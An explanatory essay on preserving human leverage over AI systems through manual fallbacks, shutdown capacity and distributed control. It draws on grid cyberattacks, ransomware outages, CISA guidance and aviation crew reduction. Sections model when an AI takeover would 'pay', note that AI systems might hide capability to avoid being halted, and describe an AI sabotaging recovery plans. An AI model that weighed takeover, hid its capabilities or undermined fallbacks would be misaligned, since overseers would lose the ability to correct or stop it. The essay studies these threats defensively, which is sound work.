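# Keeping human leverage over AI: manual fallbacks, shutdown capacity and distributed control

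## What leverage do people have over AI systems, and how could it be kept?

People have leverage over an AI system when they can withhold, stop or replace something it needs. An operator who can cut the power to a data centre has leverage over the models running there. A hospital that can go back to paper charts also has some leverage, because it can do without its software for a while.

Most AI safety research concerns alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that match what people want. Proposals to preserve human leverage are meant for cases where alignment fails, or where nobody can tell whether it has succeeded. Their main aim is to make it difficult for AI systems to take over, and to make the success of any attempt uncertain. A takeover here means that AI systems gain, by force or otherwise, control that people cannot reverse. Many of the proposed measures are long-standing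 practice in other fields. Banks require a second signature on large transfers, for example, and grid operators keep plans for restarting a dead network.

### What AI systems still need

For now, AI systems need people for nearly everything physical. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI systems without people would need robots to maintain their power supply, chips and buildings just to keep running. To make more copies of themselves, they would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power stations. AI systems also need someone to pay for their power, chips and buildings, and because they generally do not own property or sign contracts in their own name, a person or company has to hold the account, the lease and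 the operating permit.

Cotra calls the end of this dependence self-sufficiency. A population of AI systems, together with its chips, factories and robots, is self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human being had died. Whether it meets this definition depends on what people have handed over to it as well as on what it is able to do. AI systems might be able to run a power station, for example, but still not be self-sufficient because people had kept that job. People who want to preserve leverage can therefore choose to maintain some of the dependence.

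People disagree about how long the choice will stay open. Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, gave a median of about 50 years and a less than 10% chance of it happening within 20. They disagree mostly about robot bodies. Lee doubts that robot hands are close to matching human ones, and he expects repair to be the harder problem, since a robot that goes back to the factory every week is of little use. He also points to tacit knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a generally capable system could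 work out the rest by trial and error. Both are relying on judgement, without a measured trend to extrapolate.

The more useful number may be how many people the AI systems need. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and she wants somebody to map the whole production chain and track the number as it shrinks. An AI system that needs tens of millions of people can't take control without the cooperation of a large part of an industrial economy, but if it needed only a few thousand, as Cotra and Lee discuss, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough. Lee doubts that the number could fall so low before robots can do everything, because the jobs that are hard to automate are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

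Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold robust control of the world while they still depended on people for key physical tasks. So it matters whether those people are in a position to refuse.

### Why being needed is not enough

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives this a mathematical form. In his model people and an AI system bargain over a fixed stock of resources, and the AI system places no value on human welfare. It will leave people a share for two reasons only. One is dependence, written 1 − θ, the fraction of its output that it would lose without human cooperation (θ is its independence, from 0 to 1). The other is γ, the cost that people could impose on it if bargaining broke down, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources. People can stay as well off as they were before AI only while

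x_h < 1 − θ + γ

where x_h is the share of resources they need for that. In the functional form that Mohseni uses for his computations, x_h works out at 1/s, where s is the factor by which AI has raised the productivity of resources in human hands. Suppose s is 4, so that people need a quarter. If the AI system would lose 15% of its output without them and they could cost it another 5%, their leverage comes to 0.20 and they end up worse off than before AI. If they could cost it 15%, the total is 0.30 and a tolerable bargain becomes possible, though a hard bargainer on the other side might still keep them from getting it.

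The AI system's capability does not appear in the first term, so a far more productive system that still needs people for 15% of its output faces the same pressure from that term as a weaker system with the same dependence. The second term does shrink as capability grows, because γ is a fraction, and destroying the same substation removes a smaller share of a more productive system's output. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that independence grows with capability.

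Leverage requires a chokepoint, meaning a function that many others need, that cannot be replaced quickly, and that its holder can withhold. Comparative advantage, which an optimist might cite, gives people something to trade but not necessarily leverage. *AI Rights for Human Safety* imagines an AI system that is short of chips and whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Any chip it uses to pilot a maintenance robot is unavailable for that search, so it may do better to hire people to look after its servers in exchange for something it can make easily, such as a vaccine. The example shows that people would add something, but Mohseni replies that they would be as well off as before only if what they add is worth more than the share they need and nobody else sells it. If several identical groups offer server maintenance, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have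 had with no deal.

### Five measures and two purposes

Writers on the subject propose, in various combinations, five ways to keep leverage:

- Manual fallbacks are tested ways for people to keep a service going without the automation that normally runs it, often in degraded operation, that is, at reduced speed, volume or quality.
- Shutdown capacity is the physical, legal and organisational ability to stop an AI system, including by cutting its power or its network.
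- Using several suppliers and models keeps any one firm or AI system from running everything at once.
- Reserving chokepoints for people means that human beings keep the decisions and physical jobs on which much else depends, preferably under distributed control, so that no single person, firm or AI system can take a critical action alone.
- Accepted inefficiency is a cost or delay that an organisation keeps on purpose because it preserves human control, such as the wages of operators whom the software has made unnecessary on most days.

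Manual fallbacks, shutdown capacity and distributed control are meant to discourage takeover attempts and to help people recover from either an attempt or an ordinary failure, such as a bad software update. A water utility that can run its pumps by hand for a month recovers from either, whatever the AI system was trying to achieve. Discouragement works only if an AI system is choosing whether to attempt a takeover and the measure changes its choice.

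### When would takeover pay?

Take an AI system that weighs takeover against compliance. (To say that it "weighs" or "values" things here is only to say that it behaves as though it pursued goals and responded to likely results.) Let p be its chance of success, T the value to it of having control, K the damage done in winning control, F the value of trying and failing, and C the value of complying. Takeover pays when

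p(T − K) + (1 − p)F > C

The left side is the average result of an attempt. Solving for p gives the chance of success above which an attempt is worthwhile:

p > (C − F) / (T − K − F)

This holds when complying is better than failing but worse than winning. If T − K is no greater than C, no chance of success is high enough.

Suppose a successful takeover is worth T = 100 to an AI system, compliance is worth C = 60, and a failed takeover is worth F = 0. If takeover does no damage, the system does better by attempting it when the probability of success, p, is above 0.6. If winning would destroy a fifth of what the system hoped to gain, so that K = 20, the threshold rises to 60/80, or 0.75. A system that estimates its chance of success at 70% would attempt takeover in the first case and comply in the second.

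| Case | T | K | F | C | Takeover pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | p is above 0.60 |
| Damage in winning | 100 | 20 | 0 | 60 | p is above 0.75 |
| Worse failure | 100 | 0 | −50 | 60 | p is above 0.73 |
| Modest goals | 100 | 0 | 0 | 95 | p is above 0.95 |
| Modest goals and damage | 100 | 20 | 0 | 95 | never |

In the fourth row, the system already achieves most of its goals by complying. A successful takeover would gain it 5 more units and a failed one would lose it 95, so the odds of success must be better than 19 to 1 for an attempt to be worthwhile. If takeover also causes the damage in the second row, the system would be worse off than if it had complied, even if it were certain to succeed.

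The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes much the same comparison in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He stresses that T and K depend on the kind of takeover actually available to the system. A flourishing kingdom may be worth having, but if the only way to seize it is to bomb it with nuclear weapons, the winner gets a wasteland. He also treats a system's reluctance to do what the plan requires, such as lying or killing, as a separate factor called inhibition. The formula above can include it in K.

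Carlsmith's main point is that the classic case for AI risk depends heavily on the assumption that takeover is easy, with p close to 1 and K close to 0. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI system told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has really made one. Its goal is so modest that C is just short of T, and such a small gain can justify takeover only if takeover is that easy. Once success is uncertain, or available only by a few routes, the trade-off becomes much less clear. Carlsmith does not claim that the assumption is false, and a sufficiently capable system might make it true.

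The five measures touch different terms.

Manual fallbacks lower p, because an AI system that runs the electricity supply cannot extract much by threatening to stop it if people can run the supply themselves. Shutdown capacity also lowers p. It lowers F if a failed attempt ends with the system switched off for good, and raises K if people would cut power to data centres during a struggle. With several suppliers and models, a would-be usurper has to defeat the other AI systems, which lowers p, or bring them in, which lowers T because, as *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes, partners with different values will want their part of the winnings. Chokepoints reserved for people lower p. Before AI systems are self-sufficient, these chokepoints can also raise K a good deal, because a system that took control by force might be left with chip factories that nobody could operate.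 Accepted inefficiency changes no term directly, but it is needed to keep the other four measures in working order.

None of the five raises C, although the table suggests that C matters a great deal. C depends on what the system values and on how people treat it when it complies, and careless use of shutdown capacity could lower it. If people switch off every system that turns out to be highly capable, a capable system gains little by complying. Mohseni derives a related result, that if people would halt any AI system they knew to be highly capable, and hiding capability is easy enough, all highly capable systems hide it, including the aligned ones. He advises against basing the decision to halt a system on capability alone.

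All of this assumes an agent that plans and that cares about outcomes in the world over a long enough period. A system whose only aim is to deliver coffee in five minutes gains nothing from a year-long campaign for power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that even if power would help an agent reach its goal, this does not establish that the agent will pursue it. It is also an open question whether AI systems are well described as maximising expected value. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) sets out the objection that disempowering humanity has expected costs as well as benefits, and that we should not expect an AI system to try it if the costs are larger, but the paper still finds the argument for takeover worth taking seriously.

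A high K or a low F would not deter a system that ignored or misjudged the costs. Such a system would still probably fail if p, its actual chance of success, were low, even if it estimated p to be high. Fallbacks and working switches lower the actual chance of success, so they also have some value against a reckless system. It is harder to say whether they would deter a calculating one.

### Leverage when no AI system schemes

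People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. The argument rests on the claim that institutions have served people tolerably well partly because people have explicit control over them, such as through voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions could not function without people and so had to keep them fed, schooled and reasonably willing.

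In the economy, people have leverage through wages. For over a century about 60% of American GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP today. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. States have also needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. On this account, rulers had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights because they needed an educated workforce and a motivated army. Even a totalitarian government has to staff its security services with people, who can refuse an order. If AI systems do the work and police the streets, and taxes come from their owners' profits, those pressures weaken, even if every system does exactly what its owner asks.

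The nearest thing to a test of the argument is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil or similar revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Such governments tend to be more autonomous from their populations, as the argument predicts. This is a partial test at best, because a rentier state still has to keep its army and elites loyal, and nobody has yet observed a state that could do without people altogether. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that the effect of human participation is hard to recognise because it has never been absent. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours says in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* that it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are, and lists among the counterarguments that advanced AI might help people to avoid them.

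Paying people an income out of AI profits would not restore the leverage they had lost. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government gains leverage over its citizens when it supports them and no longer depends on their taxes. They suggest rules requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy and on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation in key sectors. They expect measures that limit AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because each sacrifices some value, which gives companies and states a reason to evade it.

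If the participation argument is right, emergency arrangements solve only part of the problem. Two hundred trained operators on standby could restore a power grid after a software failure or an attack, but they would not make a government need its other forty million citizens. Mohseni calculates what happens in a similar case, where a small group controls the input an AI system depends on. The group stays at least as well off as it was before AI until the system is nearly independent, but everyone else comes to rely much earlier on the goodwill of the system or the group.

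## Can people still run essential services by hand?

Power companies, factories and hospitals have all had to work manually in the past decade, usually at short notice and at a lower level of service. Their experience is the best evidence about manual fallbacks, because an organisation can have a written procedure and still be unable to carry it out, for example if the person who knew how has retired or the new valves have no handles.

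Running a service "by hand" can mean full manual operation, in which people make each control decision and carry it out themselves, for example by closing a circuit breaker in a substation. It can also mean switching from a sophisticated controller to simpler automation, such as a device that holds pressure at whatever value a person sets. Either arrangement may or may not degrade the service. A waterworks on simple automation might deliver its full supply and just use more electricity, whereas a hospital on paper charts usually treats fewer patients.

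### What a working fallback needs

Someone standing next to the equipment must be able to operate it, using information that does not pass through the failed system, such as a mechanical pressure gauge, a paper wiring diagram or a printed list of patients and their drugs. SBA Research's *The Limits to Digitalization* (2022), a set of slides from an Austrian security research centre, gives the example of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel carrier. The company stopped deliveries after a cyberattack in 2021 although the attackers had not touched the network that ran the pipeline, apparently because it depended on a billing system in its office network. A fallback plan that covered only pumps and valves would have missed this dependency.

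Manual operation also requires enough people. Keeping one post filled day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for illness and leave. A utility that had to keep two people at each of 30 substations would need about 250. They need a way to reach remote sites in an emergency, radios or telephones that do not depend on the failed network, and spare parts for whatever the failure destroyed. They also need written procedures and regular practice, such as the "Day without SCADA" exercise that SBA Research mentions. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the software a control room uses to monitor and operate distant equipment.

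Even with all this in place, operators may not have enough time. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how power grid operators work with a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and the remedy takes 5, the operators have to choose by minute 15. Even skilled operators will lose the line if they need half an hour to work out what their software used to show them.

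People still normally do some of this work by hand. Grid engineers look for solutions themselves and check them in simulations, with few automated assistants, and air traffic supervisors alone decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace. That may change. Mussi and colleagues report that railway operators are exploring several degrees of automation. In the most automated version, a system would detect a disruption, choose a new schedule and carry it out, while supervisors would review its performance and adjust its settings.

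### Ukraine, December 2015

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, intruders began switching off substations belonging to three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine, and about 225,000 customers lost power. The intruders had entered the companies' office networks through infected email attachments, probably more than six months earlier, and then used stolen passwords to reach the control software. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes control room staff watching cursors move across their own screens as the intruders opened one breaker after another.

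The most detailed public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by a team from SANS, a security training institute, working with E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information. It gives a total of at least 27 disconnected substations but treats that figure as too low. One of the three companies alone had reported 30.

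The intruders also tried to prevent recovery. They overwrote the software in the devices that carry commands from the control room to the substations, so nobody could reclose the breakers remotely, even from a clean computer. They wiped workstations, scheduled backup power supplies to cut out, and flooded at least one company's telephone lines with thousands of calls.

People could still close the breakers by hand. Field crews went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and restored the supply. In an early summary of the incident, SANS put the time to full restoration at three to six hours.

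Restoring the control systems took far longer. ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, reported in late February 2016 that all three distributors were still running under constraints (*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, 2016). Sobczak and Behr write that the companies spent months in "manual mode" because they could not trust their networks enough to go back to normal. These accounts rest mostly on interviews with staff. The American team that visited Ukraine could not examine the technical evidence itself, although E-ISAC and SANS later worked from malware samples and some technical data and considered the attack confirmed.

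Several things made the recovery possible. The breakers had local controls and still worked, although the intruders had wrecked computers and communications equipment. The companies had crews to send. People in the affected areas were used to power cuts, and hospitals and important government buildings had their own generators. The weather was also mild that day, with temperatures reaching the fifties Fahrenheit (above 10 °C) in parts of the country, in a month when Kyiv averages just below freezing. The attack was small by national standards, so E-ISAC and SANS rate its effect on Ukraine's power system as low.

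American politicians were only partly right to take the case as an argument for older technology. Senator King's office said in *King Legislation Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks* that the damage could have been worse if Ukraine had not relied on manual technology to operate its grid. But according to E-ISAC and SANS, the three distributors were attractive targets because they were automated enough for someone to open breakers remotely in a number of substations. It seems that the companies had added automation to equipment that people could still work by hand, and had not yet removed the older equipment or the staff who knew it. SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

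ICS-CERT advised organisations to plan on the assumption that the control system is actively working against safe operation. A plan for a crashed computer can rely on the backup power supply, the contact list on the shared drive and the remote access tool, but the attackers of the Ukrainian companies targeted this kind of help. The advice is important for AI because an AI system that ran a grid and was trying to keep control of it could do the same, and it might have written the recovery plan. The parts of a fallback that would still work are those the AI system cannot reach, such as manual handles, paper diagrams and people who have used both.

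### Longer outages in a factory and in hospitals

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries, lost much of its computer network to ransomware on 19 March 2019. It refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups, which took weeks. Its smelters kept producing, with more manual work than usual. The division that presses aluminium into custom shapes ran at about half its normal output in the first days and at 70–80% about a week after the attack, except for a unit making building systems, which was almost at a standstill. Hydro initially estimated that it lost 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner (roughly $35–40 million) in the first week.

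Some plants managed because retired workers came back to show their successors how to run the lines the old way. The kind of product probably mattered as well. A smelter repeats one process every day, but workers at a plant that makes parts to order need to know which customer wants which shape in which alloy, and that information was on the encrypted machines. SBA Research cites Hydro, along with an Austrian dairy company, as proof that it is valuable to be able to produce to some extent without digital technology. Hydro avoided a complete stop but still suffered heavy losses.

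Hospitals depend on information even more than factories do. Ireland's public health service switched off its computer systems across the country on 14 May 2021 after a ransomware attack. Staff went back to paper and cancelled large numbers of outpatient appointments. The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week, but restoring the systems took until September. In Vermont, an attack in October 2020 left the state's largest hospital without electronic records for nearly a month. Its cancer centre still had its building, nurses and drugs, but it had to turn patients away because staff could not see their chemotherapy plans.

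Managers can count the appointments cancelled in such episodes, but it is much harder to tell which patients did worse because a laboratory result arrived late or a nurse misread a handwritten dose. The fact that a hospital stays open using paper records is therefore weak evidence that it is running safely.

In all these cases people had done the job by hand before, often within living memory. SBA Research quotes the security analyst Dan Geer, who argues that countries that built complete analogue systems have an advantage over countries that went straight to digital ones. A service that has always been automated has no retired staff to call and no older system to return to, and the same will apply to services designed around AI from the start.

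### Keeping the worst damage out of reach of software

Manual operation also requires that the equipment survive. Field crews can reclose a breaker, but they can do little about a burnt-out transformer that takes a year to replace. SBA Research quotes the head of a Florida power company as saying that he could deal with disruption but not with the destruction of equipment like this.

The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory has developed a method to address this concern, called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. Engineers and managers first identify the few events that would be catastrophic for the organisation, such as losing several large transformers at once. They then map every system, supplier and person that bears on those events. Next they plan the attack themselves, working out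 what an adversary would need to know and control to cause the event. Finally they change the design so that the attack cannot succeed, preferably by removing the digital path altogether. An organisation does this only for its worst cases because it could not afford to treat every pump this way.

The changes can be very simple. SBA Research describes one device that keeps a spinning machine from running too fast. A weight on a spring sits on the rotating part and moves outwards as the machine speeds up. At the maximum safe speed, the weight trips a valve that releases the steam driving the machine. No command sent over a network can change the stiffness of the spring. Some safety controllers have a key switch for the same reason, and nobody can reprogram them remotely unless someone on site has turned the key.

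These devices limit how a machine can run, but they do not keep a service going. An AI system that controlled such a machine could still stop it, run it badly or refuse to run it. It could not destroy the machine by running it too fast, so people would still have something to take over. Each device protects only against the dangers its engineers anticipated; a speed limiter, for example, does nothing about excess pressure.

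The US Congress showed some interest in the idea by passing the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which was inspired partly by the events in Ukraine and became law in December 2019 (Office of Senator Risch, 2019). The bill instructed the Department of Energy to set up a two-year pilot programme in its national laboratories. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 116-71* explains that energy companies would take part voluntarily. The laboratories were to examine ways of isolating control systems from attack, including "analog and nondigital control systems", according to the bill's text as quoted by Utility Dive. The version the Senate passed included $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group to assess the results, according to ExecutiveGov. Those are research budgets, far too small to re-equip a national grid, and a voluntary pilot does not require utilities to keep or install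 anything.

### The 2025 guidance on AI

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, have since written advice on AI in operational technology, meaning the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners of critical infrastructure to give every process that uses AI a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual control. It also advises operators to set performance and safety thresholds below which they go back to a system without AI, and to explain in their emergency procedures how to bypass or replace the AI. Operators should also ask suppliers whether a product can work without a constant internet connection, and make sure they can disable its AI features themselves.

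CISA and its partners are sceptical about letting AI control equipment directly. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need in an outage, and suggest training crews to check AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or their own senses. They also prefer designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI without giving it standing access back in. An AI connected this way can't open a breaker even if its advice is bad, and operators can remove it without changing the controls.

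According to CISA, the AI closest to the machinery is typically a predictive model for tasks such as detecting faults, while language models typically work on the business side. If this is still the usual pattern, most plants could suddenly lose their AI and keep control of their equipment, though with more breakdowns and higher costs. CISA's advice is voluntary, and no company has to show anyone that its failsafe works or that its staff could cope after using it. The advice's version history lists only the first edition, dated 3 December 2025.

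### Proving the fallback first

Some writers on AI safety would require operators to show that people could run an essential service without AI before an AI system is allowed to run it. One version of the test is whether the institution could manage for 72 hours without AI, under stress, if it had to start this week.

Chemical plants are a natural place to try the idea because a few already let AI control equipment. In 2022, a controller developed by the Japanese company Yokogawa using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, ran a distillation column at a working plant for 35 days. Plants like this also have separate safety systems that shut equipment down when the pressure or temperature passes a limit, whatever the main controller is doing. These systems can stop a plant safely but can't keep it producing, and people need power stations and waterworks to keep producing.

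For a demonstration, the operator would have to define in advance what triggers the fallback, such as corrupted sensor data, controls that swing back and forth after the AI changes them, or suspected tampering. The person at the console would need the authority to switch the AI off without first calling the team that maintains it. Somebody would time the crew against a target, such as stable manual control within 30 minutes. Afterwards the AI would return only as an adviser, while people kept running the plant and compared its suggestions with their own decisions.

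One weakness of the proposal is that the test lasts only three days. The Ukrainian distributors needed months, and the Irish health service needed about four. A three-day test would show whether a crew has the skill and the information, but it would show much less about staffing, because people can cancel leave and work double shifts for three days but not for months.

Hidden dependence is harder to deal with. A drill that switches off the obvious AI system may leave others running in the supplier's demand forecasts, the maintenance schedule or the software that filters the company's email. The operator would pass the drill and discover the others only in a real emergency, much as Colonial Pipeline discovered that it depended on its billing system. Realistic drills are also risky, since switching off a working grid's controls can cause the blackout the drill is meant to prepare for. Operators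 will want to test one district at a time on a mild day, but such a test leaves out bad weather, which the Ukrainian companies were lucky to avoid.

A service that passes a test of manual operation can lose that ability as staff leave, engineers replace equipment, and skills fade without use, so a certificate from the year of installation would soon mean little. Where no manual method exists, a strict rule requiring one would effectively ban AI until the operator built one. That may be the right outcome for a few services on which lives depend, though it would be expensive.

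Even with these weaknesses, a timed test seems much better than a sentence in a policy document. If a crew takes four hours to reach stable control when the target was 30 minutes, everyone involved learns something they can act on.

### Falling back to a weaker model

Another proposal, "safe fallback", assumes that many services will not go back to manual work. The provider of an AI service prepares a weaker model, which people understand better and have more reason to trust, to take over if the main model is suspended. Suppose a company uses an advanced model to watch its network for attacks, and the provider learns that copies of the model may be helping attackers elsewhere. The provider suspends the model, tightens its filters and sends the company's requests to an older one, using instructions it has already adapted for that model and tested. The company calls in human security staff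 until the provider has found the fault.

The main attraction is that people become more willing to switch off a dangerous system. Let q be the probability that the system is dangerous, H the harm if it is dangerous and stays on, and D the cost of the disruption if they switch it off. Someone who compares expected costs will switch it off when

q > D / H

If H is $100 billion and suspending the system without a replacement would cost $10 billion, the switch is worth using only when the probability of danger is above 10%. If a backup model cuts that cost to $1 billion, the threshold drops to 1%. Warnings about AI systems will often be ambiguous, so this difference could decide whether anybody acts in time.

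The calculation assumes the backup works. Suppose there is an even chance that it has the same fault and that people have to suspend it too. The expected disruption is half of $1 billion plus half of $10 billion, or $5.5 billion, and the threshold rises to 5.5%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. An older model from the same company may have the same fault because it learned from the same data. It probably also runs in the same data centres, under the same customer account, behind the same software that routes requests. An intruder who controls that software controls both models. It is worse still if nobody notices the backup's fault, because people will believe they have dealt with the danger.

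Whether a backup model preserves human leverage therefore depends on what people could do without it. A tested backup gives people leverage over the first model because they can replace it. But if no one can run the service without the backup, they now depend on that model instead. The new dependence may be less dangerous, since a weaker model with a long record of use and few permissions is less able to exploit its position. This helps if the fear is that a highly capable system will seek control, but not if the provider itself fails or withdraws both models in a dispute.

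A backup model is most useful for gaining time. It can keep a service running for the hours or days an organisation needs to call in staff, print its records and switch to a process that does not need AI. It also helps when operators would otherwise have too little time to decide, since even a mediocre model that responds within seconds can hold a grid steady while they work out what is going on. If the organisation has no such process to switch to, its reliance on the backup model will tend to become permanent.

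CISA's advice to revert to traditional automation or manual control avoids much of this difficulty. Engineers can read a conventional controller's rules line by line, and it has no training data to share with the system it replaces. That makes it the better backup wherever it can do the job. It can regulate the pressure in a boiler, but it can't read ten thousand security reports or answer patients' messages. For work like this, the realistic alternatives are a weaker model, a great many people or a much reduced service. An operator who chooses the weaker model can still check how much leverage is left by suspending both models in the same drill and timing how long staff take to restore the service.

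## What does aviation show about smaller crews and lost manual skill?

A manual fallback depends on people whose skills may fade once a machine does their work, a process called deskilling. Airlines have faced this problem for decades. They replaced three of the five people in the cockpit with machines, then gave the autopilot most of the remaining flying. Researchers have measured pilots' loss of skill by putting working pilots in a simulator, switching off the automation and counting their mistakes.

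### From five people to two

A 1950s cockpit held a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, a Bosnian article on single-pilot airliners from Forbes BiH.

Airlines dropped the radio operator first. Long-distance radio had required Morse code, and most crews no longer needed an operator once pilots could talk to the ground themselves. The navigator, who worked out the aircraft's position over the ocean with a sextant and radio signals, stayed on many routes until around 1970. Inertial navigation systems replaced the navigator by measuring the aircraft's accelerations and adding them up to calculate where it had gone. The Boeing 747 entered service in 1970 with this equipment and no navigator.

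The fight over the flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems from a separate panel, lasted much longer. A 1948 American rule required one on any airliner weighing more than 80,000 pounds. When jets arrived, the pilots' union wanted a qualified pilot in the third seat and the engineers' union wanted an engineer, and some airlines satisfied both unions by carrying a crew of four. Engineers went on strike in February 1961 and grounded several airlines. President Kennedy appointed a commission, which recommended a crew of three and protection for the engineers' jobs. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload test, which required manufacturers to show that the proposed crew could do all the work.

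The argument resumed around 1980, when Boeing and Airbus were developing airliners with computers that monitored the engines and displayed faults on a screen. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, threatened a national stoppage but called it off when President Reagan appointed a task force. In 1981 the task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely, and ALPA accepted the result. Boeing converted 767s it had already built with a third seat. From 1989, a new version of the 747 flew with two pilots instead of three.

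These settlements dealt with safety and jobs, but none provided a way to bring back the flight engineer. If the monitoring computer fails in flight, the two pilots have to do as much of the engineer's work as they can.

### One pilot awake

A newer proposal, extended minimum-crew operations, would let airlines put fewer pilots on long flights by having one pilot fly during the cruise while the other slept. Single-pilot operations would go further and leave one person in the cockpit from take-off to landing. Forbes BiH reports that Airbus and Dassault took the idea to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2017. Airbus and the airline Cathay Pacific hoped to have smaller crews on long-haul flights by 2025, while Lufthansa took part in trials but had no plans to adopt the practice.

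EASA commissioned a study of whether flying with only one pilot awake would be as safe as flying with two. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that nobody can currently show that it would be. They drew on interviews, a large survey of pilots and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators, and worked through a flight event by event to see what the second pilot contributes.

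Much of what a second pilot contributes is noticing problems. In a 1971 experiment that simulated subtle incapacitation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds, and anywhere from 30 seconds to 4 minutes, to realise that something was wrong with their colleague. None of the sensors that Rutten and colleagues considered can match a co-pilot across the whole range of symptoms. Software that looks for odd inputs also helps little, because a pilot may have nothing to do for long periods during cruise. The second pilot also catches mistakes. On one simulated flight, the lone pilot made an error in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together.

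The sleeping pilot is a fallback, but needs time to become useful. Grogginess after waking, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes, and the pilot then needs a briefing. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeper would typically have 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask before becoming unable to act. Rutten and colleagues doubt that a captain would obey a rule to sit out the recovery period while a colleague dealt with an emergency. They also note that healthy pilots need the toilet about every two hours, but pilots in their experiments were scheduled to be alone for two and a half. Long periods alone would also conflict with the two-person cockpit rule that many airlines adopted after the Germanwings crash of 2015.

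This finding rests more on missing evidence than on measured harm. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to install, and one simulator experiment, with few crews, found that sleep inertia had no effect on performance after an interrupted rest. The proposal failed because EASA required those who wanted to remove a pilot to prove that the replacement would do everything the second pilot does, including things that appear in no job description.

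EASA now wants new cockpit technology, such as monitoring of the crew's alertness, to be tested on flights with two pilots before it would consider smaller crews. It has delayed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). EASA sees no prospect of fully single-pilot flights in the next decade, according to afm.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*. Testing the technology while keeping both pilots is slow and means paying for both the technology and the full crew, but nobody has to rebuild the old crew if the technology doesn't work well enough.

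In response to the study, Airbus said it expected to need "a well-rested and competent human pilot in command" for the foreseeable future, which leaves open how many other pilots there should be. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, thinks the company's work on advanced automation may stay at the research stage for some years. ALPA, a pilots' union whose members have jobs as well as safety at stake, claims part of the credit. Writing for the union in *RCO Update*, Francis (2025) says that 190 members of the House of Representatives and 35 senators signed letters supporting two-pilot crews.

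Supporters and opponents of smaller crews both cite fatigue. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) covers a survey published by the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions. Of the 7,200 pilots who answered in August and September 2026, 76.8% said they had fallen asleep for a moment while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. Tired pilots were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be lower. Airbus has presented its plan as a way to give crews more rest, while ALPA prefers stricter rest rules. Fatigue is also a reason not to leave one pilot alone, and in one of the Dutch-led simulator experiments, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo stretch.

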